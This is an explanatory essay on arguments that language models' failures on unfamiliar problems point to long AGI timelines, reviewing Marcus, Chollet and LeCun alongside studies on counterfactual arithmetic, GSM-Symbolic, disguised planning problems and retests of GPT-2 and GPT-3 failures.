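# Arguments for long AI timelines from failures on novel problems, and how they fared

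## The argument from failures on unfamiliar problems

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine's ability to learn and do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive, and they call an estimate of the date a timeline. One argument for long timelines starts from the mistakes of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models write fluent prose and pass hard exams, yet researchers have repeatedly found small problems that most people solve at a glance and that the models of the day got wrong. The models tended to fail on problems unlike the text they had learned from. Some researchers concluded that making language models larger would not produce general intelligence, so it was a long way off.

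A skeptic here is someone who doubts that scaling language models leads to general intelligence. Skeptics can still think the models are useful or dangerous. Three of the best known are Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who taught at New York University; François Chollet, who worked at Google when he published his case in 2019; and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was a chief AI scientist at Meta. LeCun has since left Meta to start AMI Labs, a company built around a different kind of system (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

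Their complaint predates the chatbots. In 2018, MIT Technology Review's *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* summarized Marcus's paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*. The paper listed ten hurdles for deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. The hurdles included the amount of data it needs and its poor generalization. Marcus thought the method might be "approaching a wall" and noted that he had expected as much since 2012.

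### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network: a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, its parameters. Developers show it text and have it predict what comes next. After "The capital of France is", the network returns a probability for every word in its vocabulary (strictly, for every token, which is a word or a piece of one). The text itself contains the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly, in the direction that gives the word that really came next a higher probability. The usual measure of error over a text of $n$ words is

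$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the actual word $w_i$, given the words before it. A word to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum; at 0.9 it adds only 0.11. Pretraining is this procedure repeated over an enormous collection of text, and a base model is what comes out of it. To write, the model picks a word according to its own probabilities, appends it, and predicts again. LeCun explains in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, why text suits the method: the number of possible words is finite, so a network can put a probability on each. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video.

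Pretraining scaling means improving a model by adding parameters, data and computation to this next-word training. Performance depends mainly on the size of the model, the size of the dataset and the number of training iterations, according to Wollowski's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2024), a set of lecture slides on a paper by LeCun. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI described the relation in 2020 as a set of "scaling laws", as Marcus recounts in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay in the magazine Nautilus.

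People who expected this approach to lead to general intelligence were partly extrapolating. If larger models kept predicting better, and better prediction kept bringing new skills, the obvious plan was to build larger models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that computers able to think, read legal documents and give medical advice were a few years away. The plan also had a theoretical basis, since good prediction of a proof's next line, or of the last page of a detective story, seems to take some grasp of the mathematics or the plot. LeCun had spent a decade pursuing a similar idea with video, expecting that a system trained to predict the next frames would come to represent objects and three-dimensional space. He told Manyika he was surprised that such a simple form of prediction worked so well for text.

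From late 2024, developers added a further stage of reinforcement learning to this recipe. The pretrained model produces many attempts at a problem, and the training makes the attempts that score well more likely. A computer can do much of the scoring for programs and mathematical proofs by running the program or checking the proof. The resulting reasoning models write long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Users could already get earlier models to write out steps by asking, but the new training made the practice systematic and the reasoning much longer.

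The change also moved some of the computation from training to answering. A base model that replies at once does about the same amount of arithmetic for each word, however hard the question. A reasoning model can write thousands of words of working on a hard problem and use its earlier steps in later ones. Developers can also have it make many attempts and keep the best. Computation done while the model is answering is called test-time computation. Increasing it differs from scaling up pretraining, but people in the field often call both "scaling", and much of the disagreement over who was right depends on which one a skeptic meant.

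### The four steps

Reduced to its parts, the argument goes like this:

1. Language models fail on novel problems that people find easy. (A novel problem is one that a model cannot solve by recalling or lightly adapting something in its training data.)
2. The failure shows a missing ability, and not merely too little training or a bad prompt.
3. Scaling will not supply that ability.
4. What will supply it is far off, so timelines are long.

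Marcus's Nautilus essay, which appeared in March 2022, some months before ChatGPT, has material for every step. For the first, he describes a Tesla in its self-driving mode that met a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road and recognized neither the person nor the sign. He adds some foolish continuations by GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, and the result of a contest at NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987 that generates a new dungeon for every game. A program made purely of hand-written symbolic rules beat the best deep-learning entry there by a score of 3 to 1. Marcus suspected that the fresh dungeons were the reason, since nobody can memorize them. (The contest pitted game-playing systems against each other; no language model of today's kind was on trial.)

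He then explains the failures by arguing that deep learning recognizes patterns and interpolates well between examples it has seen, but lacks the means to apply a rule to cases unlike them.

Marcus gives the most argument for the third step. He objects that the scaling laws describe how well models predict words, which is not the same as comprehension. He adds that they are observations about a trend, as Moore's law about computer chips was, and that such trends can stop. He also cites research from DeepMind and Google in which models larger than GPT-3 gained little on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and he thought the field might be near "a point of diminishing returns". The essay gives very little argument for the fourth step. Marcus writes that machines that genuinely understand language are "still a long way" off, without saying how long. A few pages later he reports feeling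 optimistic about AI for the first time in forty years, because researchers had begun to combine neural networks with symbols.

The steps are logically separate, and an honest reader can stop at any of them.

A model can give a wrong answer for many reasons. The wording may have been misleading, the input may have been in an awkward format, or the model may have needed a few more examples of that type of problem. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun complains that a model can look brilliant and then miss a very basic notion simply because nobody trained it on that version of the question. Taken at face value, that is a shortage of training. It is evidence of a missing ability only if a system with the ability would not need training on each version. This premise is attractive because people plainly don't need such training. But the inference from step 1 to step 2 depends on the premise, and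 the failure by itself does not establish it.

Even if the ability really is missing, more scale might supply it. *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, a 2022 essay by the philosopher Jacob Browning and his New York University colleague Yann LeCun, reviews earlier limits of neural networks, including two that were overcome in different ways. In the 1960s, networks could not compute non-linear functions, a problem solved in the 1980s by a new training method, backpropagation. Later, networks were held back by a shortage of data and computing power, which a large set of images and better graphics cards largely ended in 2012. Observers could not tell from the failures alone which limit needed a new method and which needed more data and computing power. To support step 3, a skeptic therefore also needs an argument about the mechanism or a measurement that stays flat while models grow. Marcus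 relies mostly on the first. Chollet also has the second, because base models barely improved on his ARC puzzles as they became much larger.

Step 3 can be right and timelines can still be short, because other methods may quickly supply what scaling does not. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet holds that pretraining scaling alone does not produce flexible intelligence. He also says that the field turned in 2024 to methods that adapt to a problem while solving it, and he credits those methods with the first significant progress on his puzzles, about five years after he published them.

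In *'Not on the Best Path'*, Marcus told Hoffmann that the new idea he thinks AI needs "could come tomorrow or it might take a decade or more". That is a sensible answer about an undiscovered idea, but it is compatible with almost any timeline.

People still go from step 3 to a claim about timelines. In *Don't expect AGI anytime soon*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked why models that already beat people at predicting the next word should still trail them at more substantial language tasks in twenty years. The author first answered that LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, agreed that deep learning must evolve a symbolic component. Their agreement, if real, supports step 3, but it doesn't answer the reader's question about how long that would take.

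Refuting the argument does not show that general intelligence is near, since there are other reasons to expect it to arrive late.

### What Marcus, Chollet and LeCun think is missing

Marcus thinks AI is missing explicit symbols and rules for operating on them. He often cites an experiment from 1998, which he described to Hoffmann, in which he trained small neural networks on $f(x) = x$, a rule that returns whatever number it is given. The training examples were all even numbers, written in binary. The networks handled some new even numbers correctly but failed systematically on odd ones. In binary every even number ends in 0, so no example had ever had a 1 in the last place. A person who had noticed the rule would copy out 1111 as readily as 1110. Marcus says the networks had approximated the function without learning it. In algebra, a rule such as $x = y + 2$ works for any $y$, however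 little that value resembles earlier ones, and he wants AI to have machinery of this kind. He proposes a hybrid in which neural networks do the pattern recognition and symbolic operations do the reasoning. He counts AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as an early success because it joined neural networks to a classical tree search.

Chollet (2019) locates the gap in learning itself. *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, relative to its starting knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the generalization. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither could prepare for, the one that becomes more skilful is more intelligent. High skill alone therefore proves little, since developers with unlimited training data can "buy" as much skill as they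 like. When someone trains a network to play a game, Chollet counts the training algorithm as the intelligent system and the finished network as a "skill program", a frozen product of the learning. More pretraining data may improve that product without making the learning more efficient. According to The Decoder, he proposes a system that writes a small program for each new problem, using a neural network to suggest promising building blocks and a symbolic search to assemble them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival definitions of AGI, raises the concern that if the definition of general intelligence is tied too closely to one class of abstract puzzle, the test may measure a knack for those puzzles instead.

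LeCun thinks that language models lack a model of the physical world and the ability to plan with it. By a world model he means something that takes the present state of the world $s_t$ and an imagined action $a_t$ and predicts the state that would follow:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

With such a model, a system can plan by starting from a desired state and searching for a sequence of actions whose predicted outcome matches it, even in situations it has never faced. The states have to be abstract summaries because the details of the world are mostly unpredictable, just as an engineer forecasts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. A plain language model, LeCun told Manyika, doesn't search this way and just produces one word after another. His favourite evidence comes from outside text. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice,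 while no company has built a fully autonomous car, according to a report on the Chinese portal Ifeng, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). A month earlier, he told an audience in Paris that language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, but says that "a few conceptual breakthroughs" have to come first.

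Marcus, Chollet and LeCun all deny that scaling pretraining is sufficient, but they largely disagree about what else is needed. Marcus and Chollet both want discrete symbolic operations somewhere in the system. LeCun wants the search to happen in a continuous space of abstract representations, not in language or any other string of tokens.

They also differ on how much knowledge to build into a system. In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, his 2022 answer to Browning and LeCun, Marcus calls this his strongest difference with LeCun. He would give a system as much existing knowledge as possible, while LeCun would have it work out as much as possible for itself. Marcus thinks that either symbols are innate or something else, not yet discovered, is innate and makes them learnable. Chollet, in 2019, also favored building in knowledge, and thought general systems should start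 with a few kinds that infants seem to have, about objects, agents, small numbers and elementary geometry.

The same result can therefore count against one skeptic's argument but not another's, most clearly in mathematics. In his reply to Browning and LeCun, Marcus pointed out that a model called Minerva still struggled to multiply four-digit numbers, and he took this as a sign that such systems learn statistical associations rather than operations. LeCun, by contrast, said in Seoul that next-word prediction does very well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, but that it breaks down in the physical world. A language model that proved new theorems would count against Marcus's diagnosis but not LeCun's.

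If a network learned genuine symbol manipulation from its training, Marcus could still claim it as an example of the hybrids he had recommended. He counts any system that uses both symbols and neural networks as a hybrid, even if it learned to use the symbols. Browning and LeCun think the real dispute is whether people must hard-code symbol manipulation or a network can learn it. If they are right, a network that learned it would count against hard-coding.

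A more recent paper disputes the diagnosis itself. Cognitive scientists have long argued that human minds must work with symbols because people combine ideas, produce novelty and learn quickly. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that modern neural networks show similar abilities. If they are right, those abilities are poor evidence for symbols in people, and a machine may have them without explicit symbols. Their argument does little to weaken Chollet's position, which concerns how efficiently a system learns, and hardly affects LeCun's.

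### The standard reply and the rejoinder

The usual answer to the skeptics is that the failures disappear in the next model. GPT-4 came out about a year after Marcus's "wall" essay, and a reader commented on Marcus's newsletter that it was a significant advance over GPT-3. Browning and LeCun make the argument more carefully. They write that critics have repeatedly announced an insurmountable wall since the 1960s, and that it proved a temporary hurdle every time. After non-linear functions came the difficulty of training, then the shortage of data and computing power, then the need for hand-labelled examples, which ended when networks learned to train on raw text.

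LeCun was defending deep learning here, not scale. In the same essay, he and Browning dismiss the idea that anyone can build human-like intelligence "just by scaling up". The history they tell is mostly one of new methods, such as backpropagation and training without labels. Only the episode of 2012 looks much like a victory for more data and faster hardware. This track record gives some reason to expect that researchers will get past the next obstacle too, which counts against step 4. It is much weaker evidence against step 3, although people often treat it as strong evidence there.

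Marcus answered that the induction is weak. Deep learning's success on problems 1 to $N$ implies nothing about problem $N+1$, he argued, just as years of rising start-up valuations did not guarantee another rise. This goes a little too far, because a long run of successes is some evidence, and the skeptics had been wrong before about what networks could do. His second point is better. Successive generations of systems keep having difficulty with the same things: building wholes from parts, reasoning, and applying what they have learned to situations unlike their training. He had described such problems in 2001, and other critics had raised them in 1988.

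Critics usually reply that fixing particular examples doesn't fix the underlying ability. Developers can train on a published failure, and a model can also learn the answer from the web page where the critic posted it. The next model then gets that question right but may still fail on similar ones. Chollet's point that skill can be gained by adding training data gives this reply a theoretical basis. It also helps him answer the complaint that critics move the goalposts by calling a task a mark of intelligence only until a computer does it. Chollet argues that we can infer general intelligence from a person's skill at chess because the person had to use it to learn the game, but we can't infer the same about a machine that acquired its skill in some other way. In his view, a single task can demonstrate intelligence only if it consists of acquiring new skills over a broad range.

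If no particular success counts, a skeptic can explain away every success, and the rejoinder can no longer be tested against what models do. To avoid this, the skeptic has to say in advance what would count as the ability, on material that the developers could not have trained on. Chollet built a test for this purpose. Marcus proposed one in 2014 and repeated it to Hoffmann a decade later. In his test, a system watches a film that is not in its training data, follows what is going on, and answers questions about why the characters acted as they did and why a line is funny. He said he would be genuinely impressed by a system that could do this.

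## What makes a problem new to a model, and how altered problems test it

Marcus's test calls for a film that is absent from the training data, but the data can still contain the film's plot, its jokes and reviews of similar films. Whether a problem is new depends on the model's training data, so the same problem can be new to one model and familiar to its successor. It also depends on which part of the problem has to be new.

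### Three kinds of novelty

The mildest kind of new problem is a new instance of a known type. The sum 4,718 + 3,865 may not appear in a model's training data, but many similar sums do, along with explanations of how to do them. A harder kind combines parts that all appear in the training data, but not in that arrangement. The most demanding kind requires a solution method that is absent from the training data, so the solver has to invent one.

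Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, give part of this distinction a notation. They write a task as

$$y = f_w(x)$$

where $x$ is the particular question, $w$ is the set of rules or conditions under which someone asks it, and $y$ is the answer. Most tests change $x$ and leave $w$ alone. Wu and colleagues wanted to know what happens when $w$ changes, as it does when someone asks for a sum in base 9.

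In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and each place is worth nine times the place to its right. To add 27 and 64, we start with 7 + 4, which makes eleven, or one nine and two, so we write 2 and carry 1. Then 1 + 2 + 6 makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. The answer is 102, whereas in base 10 it would be 91. This is the procedure children learn, except that we carry at nine instead of ten. Many textbooks explain base-9 addition, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that it was absent from the training data. It is best classed as a new combination of known parts.

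A known puzzle with renamed objects is harder to classify as new or familiar. Suppose a puzzle about stacking blocks keeps its rules, but random strings replace words such as "block" and "stack". The puzzle is unchanged for a conventional planning program, which ignores what the words mean, but a language model loses most of the clues to the kind of problem it is. The model may recognize the structure, translate the puzzle back and solve it as a familiar type, or it may work from the stated rules as if the puzzle were new. Someone who sees only the final answer can't tell which method the model used.

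A type of puzzle can also lose its novelty once its designer publishes examples, because developers can then train models on them and on thousands of imitations. Each new puzzle is still unseen, but the model may have trained on others of the same type. Chollet's ARC puzzles raise this problem, which is one reason he defines intelligence relative to a system's experience.

### Why contamination confuses both success and failure

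Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close copies of them, in the training data. A model that solves such a problem may be recalling the answer. Contamination can also affect failures, though this gets less attention. *MatheMagic* (2025) describes a test that changes the rules of arithmetic, shows the model some examples of the new rules, and counts how often it gives the answer that would be right under the old ones. Even the strongest models tested kept falling back on ordinary arithmetic, and weaker ones did so more. A model that makes this mistake may be unable to apply a new rule, or it may be able to but have a heavily practiced answer get in the way.

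Outsiders can rarely check whether a problem was in a model's training data, because most developers of leading models keep that data secret. They can instead test the model on problems written after its training ended, such as new contest problems. Another option is to alter a familiar problem so that a memorized answer no longer works but the same reasoning does, and compare the model's accuracy on the two versions. If the versions are equally hard, a model that uses a general method should score the same on both, and a lower score on the altered version probably means that some of the original score came from familiarity.

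These experiments rely heavily on the original and altered versions of a problem being equally hard, and critics have mostly attacked that assumption. Because the experiments start from familiar problems, they test the milder kinds of novelty but not the kind in which the solution method is missing.

### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

Wu and colleagues wrote altered versions of eleven tasks and gave both versions to four models from early 2023, of which OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest. When told to think step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% of two-digit additions right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. The researchers also made up a version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4's accuracy at working out what short programs would return fell from 73.5% in ordinary Python to 24.8% in the altered version. When they swapped the starting squares of the knights and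 bishops in chess, its accuracy at judging whether an opening was legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Some drops were smaller, such as the one from 98.8% to 82.7% on logic problems with premises that contradicted common sense.

A model could fail such a test by overlooking the instruction about the new rules. Wu and colleagues therefore added easy questions that required understanding the rules, such as which number follows a given number in base 9. GPT-4 got 90% of those right, so it had mostly understood the instruction.

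GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how common the altered rules were. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. That is hard to explain if GPT-4 used a single general procedure for addition, and it suggests that the model relied partly on having seen similar sums. But one worked example in the prompt raised base-9 accuracy to 48.1%, and sixteen raised it to 88.4%. The researchers stress that the gap never closed and that the gains were levelling off. Still, sixteen examples are far too few to teach addition from scratch, so GPT-4 presumably already had most of the procedure and needed help applying it.

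Wu and colleagues concede that the altered tasks may be somewhat harder in themselves. Sums in base 9 have more digits on average, and a musician asked for the seventh note of a tune in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then transpose it. People would probably be less accurate on the altered tasks too. Wu and colleagues think people can adapt given enough time, but cite other research for this and did not measure human accuracy on their own tasks.

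Later tests of this type show that training models to reason does not by itself remove the problem. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning, fell from 74.8% to 41.2% on problems with contrary-to-fact rules, and a model with 3 billion fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. *Semantic Deception* (2025) offers an anecdote about a larger system, which it calls a single data point. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 correctly worked out that a disguised question was asking for 34825 + 6071, then wrongly answered 9496. None of these results measures how the strongest models of 2026 perform on base-9 addition, and small models are a poor guide to large ones on disguised problems.

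### School arithmetic with new numbers and useless facts

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made much milder changes. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic word problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. Filling in every template 50 times gave 50 versions of the same 100-question test. They tested 25 models, most of them small and free to download.

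Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing the names, which made little difference. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range of scores on the new versions, as one would expect if some of the originals had leaked into the training data. The best models' scores hardly changed, though. GPT-4o went from 95.0% to 94.9%, and the early reasoning model o1-mini rose from 93.0% to 94.5%, while the larger o1-preview fell from 96.0% to 92.7%.

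A drop of that size may be noise. If a model has probability $p$ of answering a question correctly, its score on $n$ independent questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which for $p = 0.96$ and $n = 100$ is about two percentage points. The drop for o1-preview amounts to three or four questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found most of their differences statistically significant, but their calculation treated the score on the original questions as exact. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that this score is also only a sample, and that the differences are not significant once one allows for that. In a later version of the paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from their critics' assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. Someone who truly understands a question, they argue, will get it right whatever name the person in it has, so there should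 be almost no chance variation to allow for. They admit that people do vary, and believe without having measured it that on questions this easy they vary very little.

A rerun has since weakened part of the evidence. In the original paper, Google's Gemma-7b had the largest drop, from 50.0% to 25.6%. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), the same model goes from 48.0% to 47.7%. The big drop may have been a copying error, because the original table also lists 25.6% for a second version of Gemma-7b, which had scored 17 points lower on the unaltered questions. Other drops held up. Microsoft's Phi-2 fell from 60.0% to 39.7%, and 14 small models in the rerun all did at least slightly worse on the new versions. That agreement is some evidence of a real effect, but it is weaker than 14 independent trials would be, because all the models faced the same 100 original questions,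 which may happen to have slightly easier numbers.

The new versions do have more three-digit answers. To see whether this mattered, Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the individual calculations in the answers of one model, Gemma2-9b-it. It did 98.9% of them correctly on the original questions and 98.3% on the new ones. If a question takes four calculations, that difference would lower the model's score by about two points, but its score fell by eight.

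The paper's second alteration, adding a fact that sounds relevant but isn't, caused drops in accuracy too large to be explained by noise. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and, on Sunday, twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Both o1-mini and the much smaller Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185 instead of 190. On questions of this type, o1-preview scored 77.4% and GPT-4o 63.1%. Phi-3-mini scored 18.0%, down from 80.7% without the irrelevant facts. Some models did no better when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question.

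Some of the added facts are less obviously irrelevant than the size of a kiwi. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". Subtracting the donated items is wrong on a strict reading, but people normally assume that a condition in a question is there for a reason. The paper has no human scores for comparison. Its newest models date from September 2024, so its figures don't show whether the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 make the same mistake.

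Mirzadeh and colleagues also address step 3, suggesting that more training data would not help models to reason. They trained a small model, Phi-3.5, on 10,000 examples of problems with one extra clause. It improved slightly on problems of that type but got worse on problems with two extra clauses. This result is weak evidence for their claim because it comes from one small model, and in the same experiments o1-preview scored about as well with two extra clauses as with none.

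### Planning with disguised names

Researchers have tested more generations of models on disguised planning problems, and the results changed most on these problems. The best-known tests come from the group of Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University. He argues that ordinary language models do approximate retrieval, meaning that they produce something that resembles the plans in their training text rather than working out a plan from the rules. If he is right, a model should do much worse when the familiar words in a problem are replaced.

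The group mostly uses Blocksworld, an old planning problem in which the solver rearranges stacked blocks into a target arrangement by moving one block at a time. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave models 600 problems with three to five blocks, then the same problems with disguised names. The best ordinary model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the plain problems, but no ordinary model solved 5% of the disguised ones.

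OpenAI had released o1-preview a week earlier. It solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The disguise had been public since 2022, and o1-preview might have trained on it, so the researchers made a new one out of random strings. The model still solved 37.3% of the problems. On longer problems, with six to twenty blocks and plans of at least 20 steps, it solved only 23.6%, even with the ordinary names. When the researchers made 100 problems impossible, it produced a full plan for 54% of them. A conventional planner solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each.

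Valmeekam and colleagues accepted the result and described o1 as a different kind of system, an approximate reasoner, but still held that ordinary models rely on retrieval. Later results mostly fit that distinction. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-4.1, an ordinary model, solves 92% of a set of plain Blocksworld problems but 18% of the disguised ones. QwQ-32B, a mid-sized open reasoning model, does well on both, though it typically writes 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a disguised problem. Some other open reasoning models do badly.

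The best evidence on the strongest models comes from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, by Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), who generated 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld, using distributions from an international planning competition. These problems are far harder than the 600 from Kambhampati's group, and some involve hundreds of blocks. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. The table gives the number of problems solved with ordinary names and with random strings in their place. Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 competition, is a conventional planner.

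| System | Ordinary names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | n/a |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on disguised problems does not seem to have depended on translating them back into familiar ones. Corrêa and colleagues read the model's reasoning and found that it regularly recognized four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone, and never recognized the other four. If recognition were raising its score, the disguise should have hurt it more in the domains it did not recognize, but it solved seven fewer problems in each group.

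The remaining drop may not be purely a matter of ability either. The model wrote much longer reasoning on the disguised problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so it may have run out of tokens before solving a few of them. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) also reports that Gemini 3 Pro still performs well on disguised problems, and that its plans are close to the shortest possible. The claim that the best current systems retrieve and do not plan no longer fits the evidence.

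### From a drop in accuracy to a missing ability

A drop in accuracy on an altered problem supports the conclusion that part of the model's accuracy on the familiar version depended on familiarity. That is a narrower claim than step 2 of the skeptics' argument, which holds that a failure shows a missing ability. Wu and colleagues draw the narrower conclusion from their own results. They think a model can reason and recite at once, in different proportions, and they point out that models that did better on the ordinary tasks usually did better on the altered ones too.

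Before concluding from a wrong answer that a model lacks an ability, a skeptic has to rule out more ordinary explanations. GPT-4's errors in base 9 are weak evidence of a missing ability, because a few worked examples removed most of them. Its errors on disguised Blocksworld are much stronger evidence. GPT-4 could solve about a third of the problems in their plain form. When Valmeekam and colleagues disguised the names and gave it the key for translating them back, it solved only 10%. Language models are good at translating, so GPT-4 apparently had both skills but could not reliably use one after the other, which is a failure to combine known parts.

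So step 2 was probably true of GPT-4 on this task, but the argument works only if it is true of the whole approach. Later language models solve disguised planning problems, so GPT-4's failure was not evidence of a permanent limit on systems of this type. Step 3 concerns whether more scale or a new method made the difference.

A model that performs just as well when the names change doesn't depend on familiar words, but it may still be unable to find a method nobody taught it. Scorpion Maidu also performs just as well when the names are random strings, and it uses a search procedure that its programmers wrote.

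## Chosen examples of failure, from GPT-2 to image models

Most of the public argument about language models has relied on hand-picked examples. A critic tries prompts until the model writes something absurd, then publishes the worst results. A year or two later, someone else tries the same prompts on a newer model. Marcus's prompts have the longest history of such retests, which show how much the outcome depends on who chose the examples and how many times they tried them.

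### Marcus's prompts for GPT-2 and GPT-3

In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, Marcus (2020) tested OpenAI's GPT-2, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, by giving it the openings of passages to continue. One passage described two trophies on a table, said that another was added, and stopped before the total. GPT-2 continued with "five trophies and I'm like, 'Well, I can live with that, right?" For four plates with one cookie on each, it gave the number of cookies as "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". It correctly wrote that a person from Athens speaks Greek, but wrote that one from Mykonos speaks Creole and one from Hamburg speaks English.

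Marcus treated GPT-2 as an experiment in whether a system with almost no built-in knowledge could reach understanding from data alone. He concluded that the experiment had failed so far and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches. Besides the prompts, he reported that GPT-2 scored 20.6% on a small pilot benchmark and that its answers varied wildly from one trial to the next.

GPT-3 followed within months, with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI did not give Marcus access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts for him and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) reported six of the model's failures. In one story, you absentmindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, can't smell it because you have a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining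 table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 had the table's owner cut the door in half with a table saw. Marcus and Davis concluded that a hundred times more data had helped only a little.

They knew that rewording a prompt could turn a wrong answer into a right one. When they presented the grape juice story as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe", although with two options a guess would be right half the time. They objected that nobody can tell in advance which wording will work. That is a good reason not to rely on GPT-3 for advice, but it is weaker evidence that the model lacked the knowledge.

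Marcus and Davis published the full record in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). It lists 157 runs of about 80 prompts, nearly all at two settings, one that always picks the most probable continuation and one with some randomness. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be difficult and had first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3. Whenever the game gave a reasonable answer, they dropped the prompt without recording it. The totals therefore don't measure how often GPT-3 failed at common sense in general.

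Some of the marking was also harsh. In one prompt, a restaurant forgets to give you a spoon, so you try to drink your soup with your eyeglasses. GPT-3 had you ask a neighbor to share a spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant, which is an odd standard when the prompt already has you doing something more unusual.

### Alexander's retest

In *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander tested some of the old failures on an improved version of GPT-3 in June 2022. Its answers included three trophies, four cookies, and Greek as the language of the person from Mykonos. Alexander counted five to seven of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed as fixed, depending on how strict one is. He gave the new model 4.5 out of 6 on the published GPT-3 failures. In its completions, the person with the grape juice took a sip to find out whether it had spoiled the taste,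 and the owner of the table took its legs off.

Alexander also disputed some of the original marking. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had both completed a sentence about a person who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, by saying that the person spoke fluent Spanish, where Marcus wanted English. But Americans rarely say in English that they are fluent in English, so Spanish is a reasonable guess at how the sentence would continue. When Alexander asked for the person's most likely first language, GPT-3 wrote English. The earlier answer showed how the model had interpreted the prompt, but very little about what it knew of Trenton.

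Alexander argued that Marcus's examples had not identified a kind of intelligence that no descendant of GPT would ever match, because the next model kept getting them right within a year or two. He allowed that people might have such intelligence, and he did not claim to have refuted Marcus.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given example correctly, but he saw "zero qualitative change". He argued that the newer models had more data about how people use words but still had no model of the world. He also relayed Davis's objection that Alexander had retested only prompts the old model got wrong, so he could find improvement but not deterioration.

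### Retesting only the failures

Davis's objection matters because these models are partly random. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 80 prompts, so it passes about 40 and fails about 40. If we rerun only the failures on the same model, it will pass about 20 of them, and we might report that half the problems have gone. If we had also rerun the prompts it passed, it would have failed about 20 of those, and the total number of failures would still be about 40.

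The size of this effect depends on how consistent the model is. If it passes prompt $i$ with probability $p_i$, then the share of its failures that an unchanged model will "fix" on a second attempt is, on average,

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}$$

which is 0.5 when every $p_i$ is 0.5. If the model always passes half of the prompts and always fails the other half, the share is zero, and a retest of the failures is perfectly fair.

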